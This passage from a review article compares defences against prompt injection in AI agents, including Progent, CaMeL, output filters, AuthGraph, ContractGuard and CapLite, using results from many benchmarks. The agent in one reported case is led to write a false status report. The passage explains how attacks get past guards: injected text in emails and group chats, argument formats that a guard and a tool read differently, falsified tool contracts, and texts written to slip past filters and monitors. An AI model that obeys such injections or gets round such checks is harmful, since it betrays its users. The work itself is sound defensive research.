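| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
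| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The last two columns are based on few successful attacks. Over all three runs in the bank and Slack settings, 17 of 336 standard attacks and 13 of 336 adaptive ones succeeded. The adaptive attack may also have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the instruction look harmless to the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow it.

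The office results don't help the comparison because every attack failed, with or without Progent. When the user asked for a summary of appointments, for example, the model received the injected instruction but did not follow it. Including these zero success rates lowers all three averages by a third.

The results varied little between runs, but each run used the same tasks and a setting that removes most randomness from the model, so the small variation is little evidence of how results would vary on other tasks. A stronger model might also follow injected instructions more competently, or write better policies. Progent's developers ran similar attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, which is consistent with these results.

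Neither figure covers attacks that use only calls the policy already permits. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment, probably the most important one, because Progent would allow such calls by design. They also did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's weights. They describe their result as preliminary, but their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security products on the same approach as Progent.

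### A filter that looks for known secrets

A much longer experiment tested a guard on a chatbot's replies instead of its tool calls. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's system message. An attacking model tried to extract them by sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, basing later messages on the ones that had come closest. Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off.

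Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Security rules in the system message lasted 49 rounds before a reply gave away nearly everything. Marking the user's text as data lasted 84 rounds, stating an order of priority lasted 247, and putting rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. But an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system message, leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

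Deep and colleagues measured leaks in a way that weakens this result. Their scoring program searched replies for the secrets and for long word-for-word passages from the system message. The filter searched for much the same text, so it blocked nearly everything the program could count. A reply that conveyed a secret in another form could have passed the filter without affecting the score. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker could not use prompts to change the filter's rule, but it does not show that the secrets were safe.

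A check written in code can still fail. The defence that failed soonest, after 39 rounds, combined a classifier with fixed patterns that blocked messages resembling known attacks. Attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, so a list of patterns will always miss some. The output filter's task was easier because the developer knew exactly which text it had to find.

The model-based defences also worked better together than separately. With all of them in place and no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored high enough to have revealed a whole secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking such defences.

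### When the model obeys but the guard refuses

Aljumaily and colleagues recorded both what the model tried to do and what happened. Besides their simulations, they ran two real open models on 13 tasks, with 156 attacked runs for each combination of model and defence. The strictest guard permits only the calls the current task needs and prevents confidential data from leaving. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attack took effect.

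| Defence | 1.5B model: proposed | 1.5B model: took effect | 7B model: proposed | 7B model: took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Thorough checks on arguments | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Strictest guard | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Marked data and a learned detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

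The models proposed the attacker's call about as often with the guards as without them. Behind the strictest guard, the larger model proposed it in 84% of runs, but the attack took effect in only 8%. Those successes all came from one task, in which every attack succeeded in getting the agent to write a false status report about pressure readings. The guard permitted the report because the user had asked for one, and no rule checked whether its contents were true.

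On the larger model, the learned detector did better than any guard and did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. These were fixed attacks, however, and PIGuard also blocked every attempt by a fixed attack before AutoDojo got past it. On the smaller model, the detector let 10% of attacks through, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 50% to 37%.

Simple and thorough checks on arguments performed equally well because the attacks did not vary the format of the arguments. Aljumaily and colleagues tested such variation separately with 33 attack variants. The list of allowed tools would have let through 27, the simple checks 18, the thorough checks 6 and the strictest guard 1. Many of the variants worked because the guard and the tool interpreted the same argument differently, such as a file path or recipient list in an unusual form. This is a flaw in the guard's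 code, and an attacker can exploit it even when the written policy is right. The usual fix is to convert each argument to one standard form before checking it, and to refuse anything the guard cannot interpret.

Coding assistants that approve commands by checking them against a list are especially exposed to this kind of flaw. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, has a complicated grammar, and one line can contain several commands. If the guard parses a line differently from the shell, the shell can run a command the guard didn't approve.

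Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated adding human approval and data tracking to a guard. Requiring approval for the most severe actions added nothing, because the strictest guard had already blocked them. Requiring it for lesser actions too, once the agent had read untrusted data, cut attack success from 23.1% to 8.7% with a fully compromised model. This produced about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. When the simulated tracking failed completely, harm rose only to the level seen with the guard alone.

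Gaps in the policy did more damage. If each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, average harm with the strictest guard rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale. Without any guard, the compromised model could still carry out a severe action in 17.3% of runs, even when limited to one approval request per run. All these figures depend on assumed error rates for reviewers and tracking.

### Attacks on a live machine

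*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's files and accounts, on a real server with test email and chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The 169 attacks arrived through channels such as email, local documents, group chats and code repositories. Their goals included transferring money, turning off the firewall and sending out a summary of the inbox. Without an added defence, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

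Attacks through group chats succeeded every time with all five models, because OpenClaw passed messages from any group member to the model with the same label as the user's own. Attacks through email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model.

Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of fixed rules. The first searched incoming text for patterns typical of injections. The second checked each tool call and allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, attack success fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the second layer sent eight of 899 calls to a person and blocked one.

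The zero is a narrow result because Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for the particular resources that these attacks targeted. They say the defence should not count as general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped if the call went to a person for review, although a real user might approve it. The low rate of interruptions may not hold in other settings, because their special rules did not apply to many of the tools in the ordinary tasks.

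### The conflicting result from INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose only tool is a command line. At each step the agent writes one shell command, which may read a file, edit code, install software or contact a website. The benchmark has 40 tasks, mostly software work, and 56 attacks hidden in places such as project files and program output. With no defence, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded across 19 models, as judged by a language model.

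The researchers built shell versions of Progent and CaMeL and tested each on 200 combinations of attack and task for each of five models. The table gives the attack success rates according to the judge.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style gate | Progent for the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
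| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

None of the reductions in attack success is large enough to distinguish from chance. The only clear change is an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in data, did much better. It cut attack success by 55% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters (from 25.8% to 11.5%) and by 74% for a 70-billion-parameter model (from 29.6% to 7.8%).

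### What may explain the conflict

If an agent decides to obey the attacker and the gate replaces its command with a harmless one, INFUSE's judge may still count the attack as successful. The judge is instructed to mark a run as compromised if the agent shows any sign of following the injected instructions, even partially. The matching guide for human annotators treats a run as compromised if the injection altered the agent's actions or decisions, even if the agent tried to obey and failed. The judge reads the agent's reasoning as well as its commands, and the scoring rules make no exception for blocked commands.

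In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the larger model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of runs behind their strictest guard, compared with 86% with no defence. Counting proposed calls would therefore show almost no benefit from the guard, even though it cut the share of runs in which the attack took effect from 86% to 8%. SecAlign would do well on either measure because it makes the model less likely to propose the attacker's call.

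INFUSE has a second score based on actual changes, such as altered files, to the machine where the agent worked, but Nguyen and colleagues report only the judge's score for the two gates. Their results suggest that the gates did not make the models less willing to obey, but do not show how much damage the gates prevented.

The Progent version clearly blocked a lot, since it cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with data. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, task success fell from 54% to 17%. Some of the blocked commands may have been the attacker's, but the gate may also have mostly blocked useful work and let the attacks through, and the judge's score cannot distinguish these cases.

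The type of tool is another possible explanation. In AgentDojo, a payment is a separate call with a recipient and an amount, so a rule can check both. In INFUSE, the gate has to determine what a line of shell code will do. The same editing command may fix a bug or weaken a security setting, depending on which part of the file it changes. A rule that allows the agent to edit the project will often allow both kinds of edit.

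Nguyen and colleagues tested the gates on 20 of their 56 attacks. Several of the 20 made small changes to project files, such as lowering a version number or turning on debugging. None involved stealing data, so the test barely exercised controls on where data can go, which are among CaMeL's main strengths.

The shell versions also left out important parts of the originals. The INFUSE version of CaMeL omitted the program written in advance and the quarantined model. It kept the ordinary agent, which read the untrusted text and chose the next command, and added a gate with a policy based on the user's request. Nguyen and colleagues say their conclusions apply to their shell versions, not to every form of CaMeL or Progent, but the result is still a useful warning to anyone planning to add a similar gate to a command-line agent.

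None of this fully explains why the judged success rate rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main benchmark, that model scored low because a spending limit cut runs short, which may also have lowered the baseline here. The judge is also unreliable on individual runs. In a human-labelled sample, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent complied with the attack.

INFUSE uses fixed attacks, so SecAlign's advantage there does not show that training holds up better than a guard against an attacker who adapts. Narisetty and colleagues cite an adaptive test in which attacks on the same version of SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time.

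The success rates also depend on the software around the model. INFUSE used a simple research agent. Nguyen and colleagues repeated attacks that had succeeded against that agent, using the same models in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which give the model more structured tools. Only 102 of the 456 attacks succeeded again. Some of that drop would occur in any repeat, since the researchers had selected attacks that worked the first time.

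### Attacks that cross between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with their three connected CaMeL agents that guarding each agent may not protect the group. To measure how often injections get through this way, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. They tested five models on 949 attack cases each, with CaMeL's tool-call policies turned off.

Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the average fell to 0.2%, or about nine successes in 4,745 runs. In each of those successes, untrusted text had entered the instructions that one agent wrote for another.

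Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that any group of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool is vulnerable in this way for some request, even if every agent protects its own plan. They assume that users can make requests that lead one agent to include a tool's result in its instructions to another. The low rate in the benchmark may therefore reflect how seldom its tasks lead agents to do this. An attacker who knows how the agents are connected could look for requests that do.

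Their solution, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. To enforce this, the interpreter that runs each agent's plan rejects any written instruction to another agent if the instruction depends on a tool result. The values keep their provenance labels when they pass to the next agent. No attack succeeded against this version. Outside data can still determine which of several prepared steps an agent takes, but it cannot add a new one.

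On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the extra protection of multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

In the undefended systems, almost all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, so this fixed set of attacks cannot measure how much security CaMeL would add to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as general immunity, since adaptive testing elsewhere has found successful attacks against every leading model it covered.

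## How the inputs to the rules become the weak point

Several experiments test the critics' claim that a fixed rule is only as reliable as its input. Even without an attacker, MENTOR did far worse with a poor labeller than with no rules. Other researchers have added an attacker and tested learned filters' verdicts, tool-call values, tool descriptions, and the policies that language models write.

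### Verdicts from learned filters

Suppose a company adds a rule that its agent may read a message only if a filter has marked it clean. The rule is deterministic, but the filter is a trained classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of twelve defences that Narisetty and colleagues cite, tested how reliable such verdicts are. Its team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

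Four of the twelve defenses are filters. The others rely on the wording of the prompt, on training the model, or on something the attacker does not know. Nasr and colleagues used four methods of attack. Three are automated and repeat a loop of proposing a text, scoring how well it works, and revising the best candidates. The first uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The second has a language model rewrite the most successful texts so far. The third uses the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The fourth method was an online competition with more than 500 participants.

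| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Wording of the prompt | above 95% |
| RPO | Wording of the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test phrase | bypassed in every case |
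| MELON | Hidden second run | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, which is users trying to make a model produce harmful content. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and set no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that these defences can fail, but not how much effort a typical attacker would need.

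The attacker also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not get. Without such scores, AutoDojo's attacker got past PIGuard much less often, though that test used a different agent. Many of the texts that passed the filters looked like routine office procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many legitimate messages. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

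MELON is the closest of the twelve to a rule layer. It runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the retrieved text. The comparison is a simple, fixed rule, but the second run's calls depend on how the model reacts to the attacker's text. An attacker who knew the design could write text that took effect only in the first run.

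The results count against any rule that relies on a filter to judge whether a text is safe, though Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The results are not evidence that an attacker can use persuasive text to change the outcome of a check by CaMeL's interpreter or against a list of permitted recipients, because none of the twelve defences is a purely deterministic guard.

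*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of these defences with six adaptive attacks and averaged the success rates of the most successful attack against each defence. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks used only 40 cases, selected because they were vulnerable, while the fixed attacks used 420, so the choice of cases may explain part of the increase.

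He et al. argue that all these defences check whether a text looks or behaves like an injection, and that an attacker can change both without changing the attack's goal. They instead trained a model to reason about whether its next tool calls follow from the user's task. Each of the six attacks succeeded against this model less than 10% of the time. They did not compare it with system-level defences such as CaMeL.

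A check on whether an action fits the user's task can also miss an attack whose goal resembles a helpful step in that task. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that tones down commanding language in retrieved text and checks whether the agent would still make the same call. The agent may take a step that seems helpful without any command, so the attacker can leave out the commanding language and the call passes the check.

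### False values in a call the task needs

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon built a benchmark made up entirely of task tampering, such as changing the size of a refund or a user's access level. Its 90 cases cover three simulated settings: a company's office assistant (28 cases), an agent that maintains an open-source software project (31) and an agent that settles disputes on an online marketplace (31).

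The attacker is always a legitimate participant, such as a vendor, a code contributor or a buyer. The attacker can write only where that role normally allows and does not know the user's exact request. In every case, the request either settles the disputed decision or names a record or procedure that does, so an agent that follows the request carefully can always find the right answer.

In the refund dispute, the buyer can argue in several ways for $1,074.99 instead of the $899.99 on record. Zhang and colleagues sorted the attacks by which of the agent's beliefs they try to change, and wrote up to three versions of each. The table gives average attack success rates across all cases with no defence, with Progent, and with a component of another defence, DRIFT, that uses a language model to remove injections from tool results.

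| Belief under attack | False claim in the refund case | No defence | Progent | DRIFT's text removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | Refunds for damaged items include a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 18.6% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system cannot process a smaller amount | 19.0% | 17.0% | 3.9% |
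| The meaning of a record | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 18.1% | 12.1% |

The goal attacks most resemble the instructions in earlier benchmarks. In tests with two models, DRIFT completely removed 78% to 85% of them, but only 26% to 34% of the attacks that used a false fact or a misleading explanation of a record. The choice of cases cannot explain a gap this large. Without a defence, only the attacks on decision rules were clearly more successful than the goal attacks.

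One dispute concerned a used camera worth $2,799.99. The buyer had measured its faults, and the marketplace's policy counted such measurements as objective evidence. All five models ignored the seller's evidence when it was only an instruction to refuse the refund, but three of them refused the refund when the evidence contained an invented report from the manufacturer's service centre.

The five models were DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model faced 1,343 attacks on a single belief and 90 that combined several, and every attack was run once against each defence. An attack succeeded if a harmful change specified in advance appeared in the agent's actions or output. Programs checked values such as amounts and recipients, and a language model judged free text. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of the automatic scores in a sample.

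| Defence | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, text removal only | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, with plan and checklist | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
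| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

Progent's small reduction in attack success could be due to chance. It also came entirely from the office setting, where attack success fell from 14.8% to 6.4%. In that setting, task success when there was no attack also fell, from 92.1% to 43.6%. In the other two settings, attacks succeeded slightly more often with Progent than with no defence.

### Why the guards blocked so few harmful calls

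Zhang and colleagues counted the harmful calls that agents proposed when running on GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and how many of those calls the guards blocked. DRIFT's plan and checklist blocked none of 26 with GLM-5 and three of 31 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.7%, the highest of the four rates). Progent blocked five of 64 with GLM-5 and three of 52 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the refund case, a policy based on the user's request can establish before the agent starts work that the agent will need the refund tool. It cannot specify the correct amount, because the request refers to the order record without giving the number. The policy has to leave the amount open or fill it in from what the agent reads later. A refund of $1,074.99 then uses a permitted tool and has an amount of the right type. The few blocks all came from checks on arguments, and checks on which tool the agent was using blocked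 no harmful call.

Running the agent several times and taking the most common answer does not solve the problem either. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that every run reads the same planted text, so a false value can appear in all of them.

ARGUS allows a tool call that changes something only if it finds support for the call in the user's request or in retrieved content it has not flagged as suspicious. This cut attack success by more than Progent did, but an invented fact that does not look suspicious can still count as support.

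CaMeL was the only defence that worked about equally well against all six kinds of false belief. Zhang and colleagues wrote its policies so that values such as amounts and recipients had to come from trusted fields. The buyer's argument for paying $1,074.99 therefore makes no difference, because the number comes from the buyer. But CaMeL completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, and an agent that rarely finishes its work has few chances to do harm. If CaMeL had only made tasks fail at random, and attacks had failed in the same proportion, attack success would have fallen from 17.0% to roughly 2.4%. The measured rate was 1.3%, so the checks probably blocked some attacks, but most of the reduction could have come from unfinished work.

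CaMeL's main result on AgentDojo was much higher, so the low figure here may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL. They caution that their results describe their own versions of the runtime defences. Their attackers also did not adapt to the defences, so attacks could succeed more often in practice.

Zhang and colleagues got fairly good results with a much simpler measure. They added a description of each setting to the prompt and named the sources the agent should trust most. Attack success fell to 8.9%, and the agents completed 99.3% of ordinary tasks. They warn that these figures may overstate the benefit, because the added text contained the same principles they had used to design the cases. The model can also ignore the prompt. Still, the result suggests that the model, like a guard, benefits from information about who is allowed to make which decisions.

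### Tool descriptions that misstate what a tool does

In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) examine Risk-Aware Causal Gating, their earlier system for controlling which tools an agent can see. An agent that cannot see the tool for transferring money cannot call it, even if the agent obeys every injected instruction.

The gate decides which tools to show by reading a "contract" for each one, which lists the conditions the tool needs to run, its effects, cost and risk level, and any authorisation it requires. The gate uses these contracts to find the lowest-cost sequence of tools that leads from the current situation to the user's goal. It shows the agent only the next tool in the sequence, and checks for authorisation first if that tool is high-risk.

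Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email. Sending mail does not help produce a summary, so the email-sending tool is not in the sequence. Changing its label from high-risk to low-risk makes no difference, because the gate never considers it. But an attacker can change the gate's decision without changing its code by supplying a false contract, which states that the tool can run immediately and produces the requested summary. The tool then becomes the shortest route to the goal, so the gate shows it to the agent, and an injection elsewhere can tell the agent to use it.

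Iyer and Babu tested this with a registry of 100 tools, eight of them dangerous, and a simulated agent that obeys every injection. They falsified parts of the contracts with no further protection in place:

- Falsifying the conditions and effects together made the attack succeed every time.
- Falsifying only the conditions or only the effects never worked.
- Falsifying only the risk level or only the authorisation requirement worked 25% of the time.

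The paper concludes that accurate effects matter more than accurate risk labels, but its figures support only the narrower claim that conditions and effects together matter most. A false risk label alone can still let an attack succeed when the legitimate task already involves a dangerous tool.

The proposed solution, ContractGuard, corrects the contracts before the gate reads them. It needs a trusted, signed reference copy of each contract. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature. It compares the conditions, effects, risk level and authorisation requirement with the reference copy and restores any that differ. When a tool runs, ContractGuard discards any effect that the contract does not list, so that the tool cannot falsely record that someone has authorised the next step.

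Iyer and Babu tested ContractGuard by listing 256 combinations of changes an attacker could make for each of the eight dangerous tools, 2,048 in all. With no checks, or with only the first one or two, at least one combination worked for each of seven tools. The agent could legitimately get authorisation to use the eighth, so reaching it did not count as a successful attack. With all three checks, no combination worked. An earlier version of the second check covered only the effects that grant authorisation. Iyer and Babu extended it after they found through the search that an attacker could keep a trusted signature and delete a tool's authorisation requirement.

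They then replaced the simulated agent with six commercial or open models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-OSS-120B. Without ContractGuard, false conditions and effects led every model to call the dangerous tool in every trial. With all three checks, no model called it. This close agreement between models is expected, since a model cannot call a tool it isn't given.

The zero follows almost directly from the design, because ContractGuard replaces false entries with the reference values. ContractGuard is useful mainly because it reduces many sources of trust to one that engineers already know how to protect. For example, a signed reference copy would expose a tool that changes its description after the user has approved it. But if an attacker alters the reference copy, ContractGuard will insert the attacker's values. A signature also cannot correct a mistake by the person who wrote the contract.

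ContractGuard checks effects after an action runs, so it can stop an undeclared effect from influencing the gate's next decision but cannot recall an email or a payment. Iyer and Babu recommend combining it with a trial run, a sandbox or human confirmation for irreversible actions. Their benchmark represents tools and effects as symbols, so it does not measure how hard it is to write accurate contracts for real tools or how much the checks would slow an agent down.

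### Taking each value from an entitled source

The refund attack would fail if the guard accepted an amount only from the order record. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a system that makes this kind of check. In their example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. An attacker has put a false flight code in a hotel listing.

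Before the agent reads anything, a planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected calls and where the value of each important argument may come from. For instance, the flight code must come from the flight search. Another model records the agent's steps as it works. A checker compares this record with the plan and finds that the booking's flight code is not among the flight search results. It blocks the booking without having to recognise anything suspicious in the hotel listing.

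The checker works in three stages:

1. Once the agent has completed the plan, code blocks any further call to a tool outside the authorised set.
2. If the agent calls an unexpected tool earlier, a language model decides whether the call is a harmless extra step.
3. For each important argument, the checker looks for the value in the original text from the permitted source. If it finds no exact match where one should exist, or if the value is a conclusion drawn from the text, a language model decides.

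With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, while task success without attack fell only from 79% to 76%. On the more open-ended AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task success from 53% to 51%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, task success on AgentDyn fell further, from 50% to 37%. In the same comparison, CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks and Progent at most 7%. Compared with an undefended agent, AuthGraph took 1.87 times as long and used 4.23 times as many tokens, while CaMeL took 9.21 times as long.

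Removing AuthGraph's check on sources raised attack success to 18%. Removing the second stage instead, in which a language model judges unexpected calls, raised it to 21%. Much of AuthGraph's protection therefore still depends on a language model's judgement. These results come from the attacks in the two benchmarks, and an attacker who adapted to the checker might do better.

Wang and colleagues prove that injected text cannot affect the original plan, because the planning model has not read any. The proof does not cover tasks such as answering whatever urgent emails have arrived, which require the planning model to read the emails and extend the plan. Code limits the model to tools chosen in advance, but an injection may still influence how the model uses them.

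AuthGraph also cannot help when a permitted source returns false data. If an attacker corrupts the flight search, the false code still comes from the permitted source, so it passes. A similar problem arises when one tool returns text from several people. In Zhang and colleagues' marketplace, a single call can return the order, both parties' evidence and their messages. A rule that the refund amount must come from this tool would accept an amount from any of these. The rule would have to specify the order field, as Zhang and colleagues did when they labelled data for CaMeL, though they did not test AuthGraph.

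An agent can reach the correct amount without using the correct source. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) proposes keeping the task and a claim the same while changing only whether the claim's source has authority. If the agent's action depends on that authority, it should change when the source loses it.

Some users ask the agent to do whatever a document says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two successful attacks on CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, both on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. CaMeL's planning model never read the file, but it wrote a program that could carry out any instruction the file contained, so the attacker could choose the action. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Several independently designed systems failed on the same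 kind of task, and the paper describes this as a basic limit of tracking where information comes from. The user has given the document authority, so the guard cannot block its instructions as unauthorized.

### Removing the policies that models write

AuthGraph, Progent and DRIFT all depend on a language model to work out what the user has authorised. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how well 15 open models do this. Thirteen were small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest had 35 billion. Each model acted as the agent and wrote whatever its defence needed, such as a policy or a program. The table gives the results for 13,935 attacked runs of AgentDojo per defence.

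| Defence | What the model writes for the guard | Successful attacks | Task success under attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and checklist | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | No permissions | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

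Attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. DRIFT completed fewer than 10% of tasks on the other four models, so the lack of successful attacks there is weak evidence that it works. Progent's policies were also too strict in places, blocking 25% to 77% of the agents' tool calls that would change something. CaMeL's programs rarely let an attack through, but they often failed to run, in up to 68% of cases with one model.

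Larger models did not solve the problem. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success with Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. Without Progent, it rose from about 7% to 30%, so Progent stopped a little over half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded at both sizes. These results may not carry over to the best commercial models, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

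Cardei and colleagues found a smaller weakness of the same kind in CoDA, which enforces a policy while the model writes a tool call. When a language model selected the policy, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of AgentDojo's banking scenarios and in none of the other three settings.

CapLite avoids the problem by using fixed code to decide what the agent may do. The code treats a tool as read-only if both its name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "list", and as one that makes changes if either begins with a verb such as "send" or "pay". It refuses to run any other tool. It also picks out the arguments that determine whom or what an action affects, such as recipients, amounts and web addresses.

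A language model then plans all the changes before it reads any outside data, and no later step can add another. The agent can still look up information while it works. Before each planned change, code checks that every recipient, amount or similar value appears exactly in the user's request. If the user asks to pay Ana $100, the agent cannot pay anyone else, and it cannot pay Ana $1 because "1" is part of "100". If the request does not contain a value the agent needs, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

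No attack succeeded in the main test or in three others, including two that Xu and colleagues designed against CapLite. When they removed the check on values, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they let the planning model add changes after reading outside data, 53 succeeded, because some attacks could use values already in the user's request.

CapLite's main drawback is that it leaves many tasks unfinished. Without an attack, it completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent. In 43% of the failures, the planned changes were wrong or incomplete. Only about 8% to 12% involved a request for confirmation, which went unanswered in the test and counted as a failure. CapLite used the fewest tokens, but CaMeL completed clearly more tasks on two of the better small models.

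CapLite does not check message text, dates, times or the agent's final answer. An injection could give a meeting the wrong time or insert a false account number into the office assistant's morning email. CapLite would also do little to settle the refund dispute on its own. The user's request refers to the order record without giving the amount, so CapLite would have to ask the user to approve $899.99 just as it would $1,074.99. The decision would depend on whether the user checked the record before approving.

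Xu and colleagues also assume that the tools' names and descriptions are accurate. A tool that deletes files would count as read-only if its name and description both began with "get", and the agent could then use it without having planned the deletion. CapLite does not depend on a policy written by a model, but its tool descriptions still need the kind of protection that ContractGuard provides.

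## Whether the rules can be written, and what they cost

A guard can enforce a requirement only if someone has stated it precisely enough for code to check. Companies can often write such rules for an agent with one narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, and the rules may help the agent finish its tasks. When an assistant has to act on whatever it reads, similar rules can block most of its useful work.

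### How rarely benchmarks state their requirements

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents and sorted them by the instructions each gives the agent.

| Instructions about security or safety | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| A general goal with undefined terms | 19 |
| Checkable rules for everything the agent does | 5 |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | 2 |
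| Unclear | 5 |

So 68 of the 80 (85%) contain no verifiable requirement. A typical general goal is that the agent should refuse "unsafe" requests, with no definition of "unsafe". In AgentHarm, an agent should refuse to forge a passport for its user, although nobody has told it to put safety before obedience.

Hong and colleagues tried to recover the missing rules from the test data and found contradictions. In two tasks from one benchmark for sales software, a user asks nearly the same question about whether a sales lead should count as qualified. The correct response is a refusal on privacy grounds in one task and an answer in the other, so no single rule fits both.

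Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' needs. A bank may have detailed rules that no benchmark includes. But the lack of detailed rules in benchmarks makes guards hard to evaluate. A guard needs a policy, so researchers often have to write one themselves, sometimes after seeing the attacks.

Five benchmarks have rules covering everything the agent does, and all five test agents with a fixed job and a limited set of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has rules this complete.

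### Which requirements code can check

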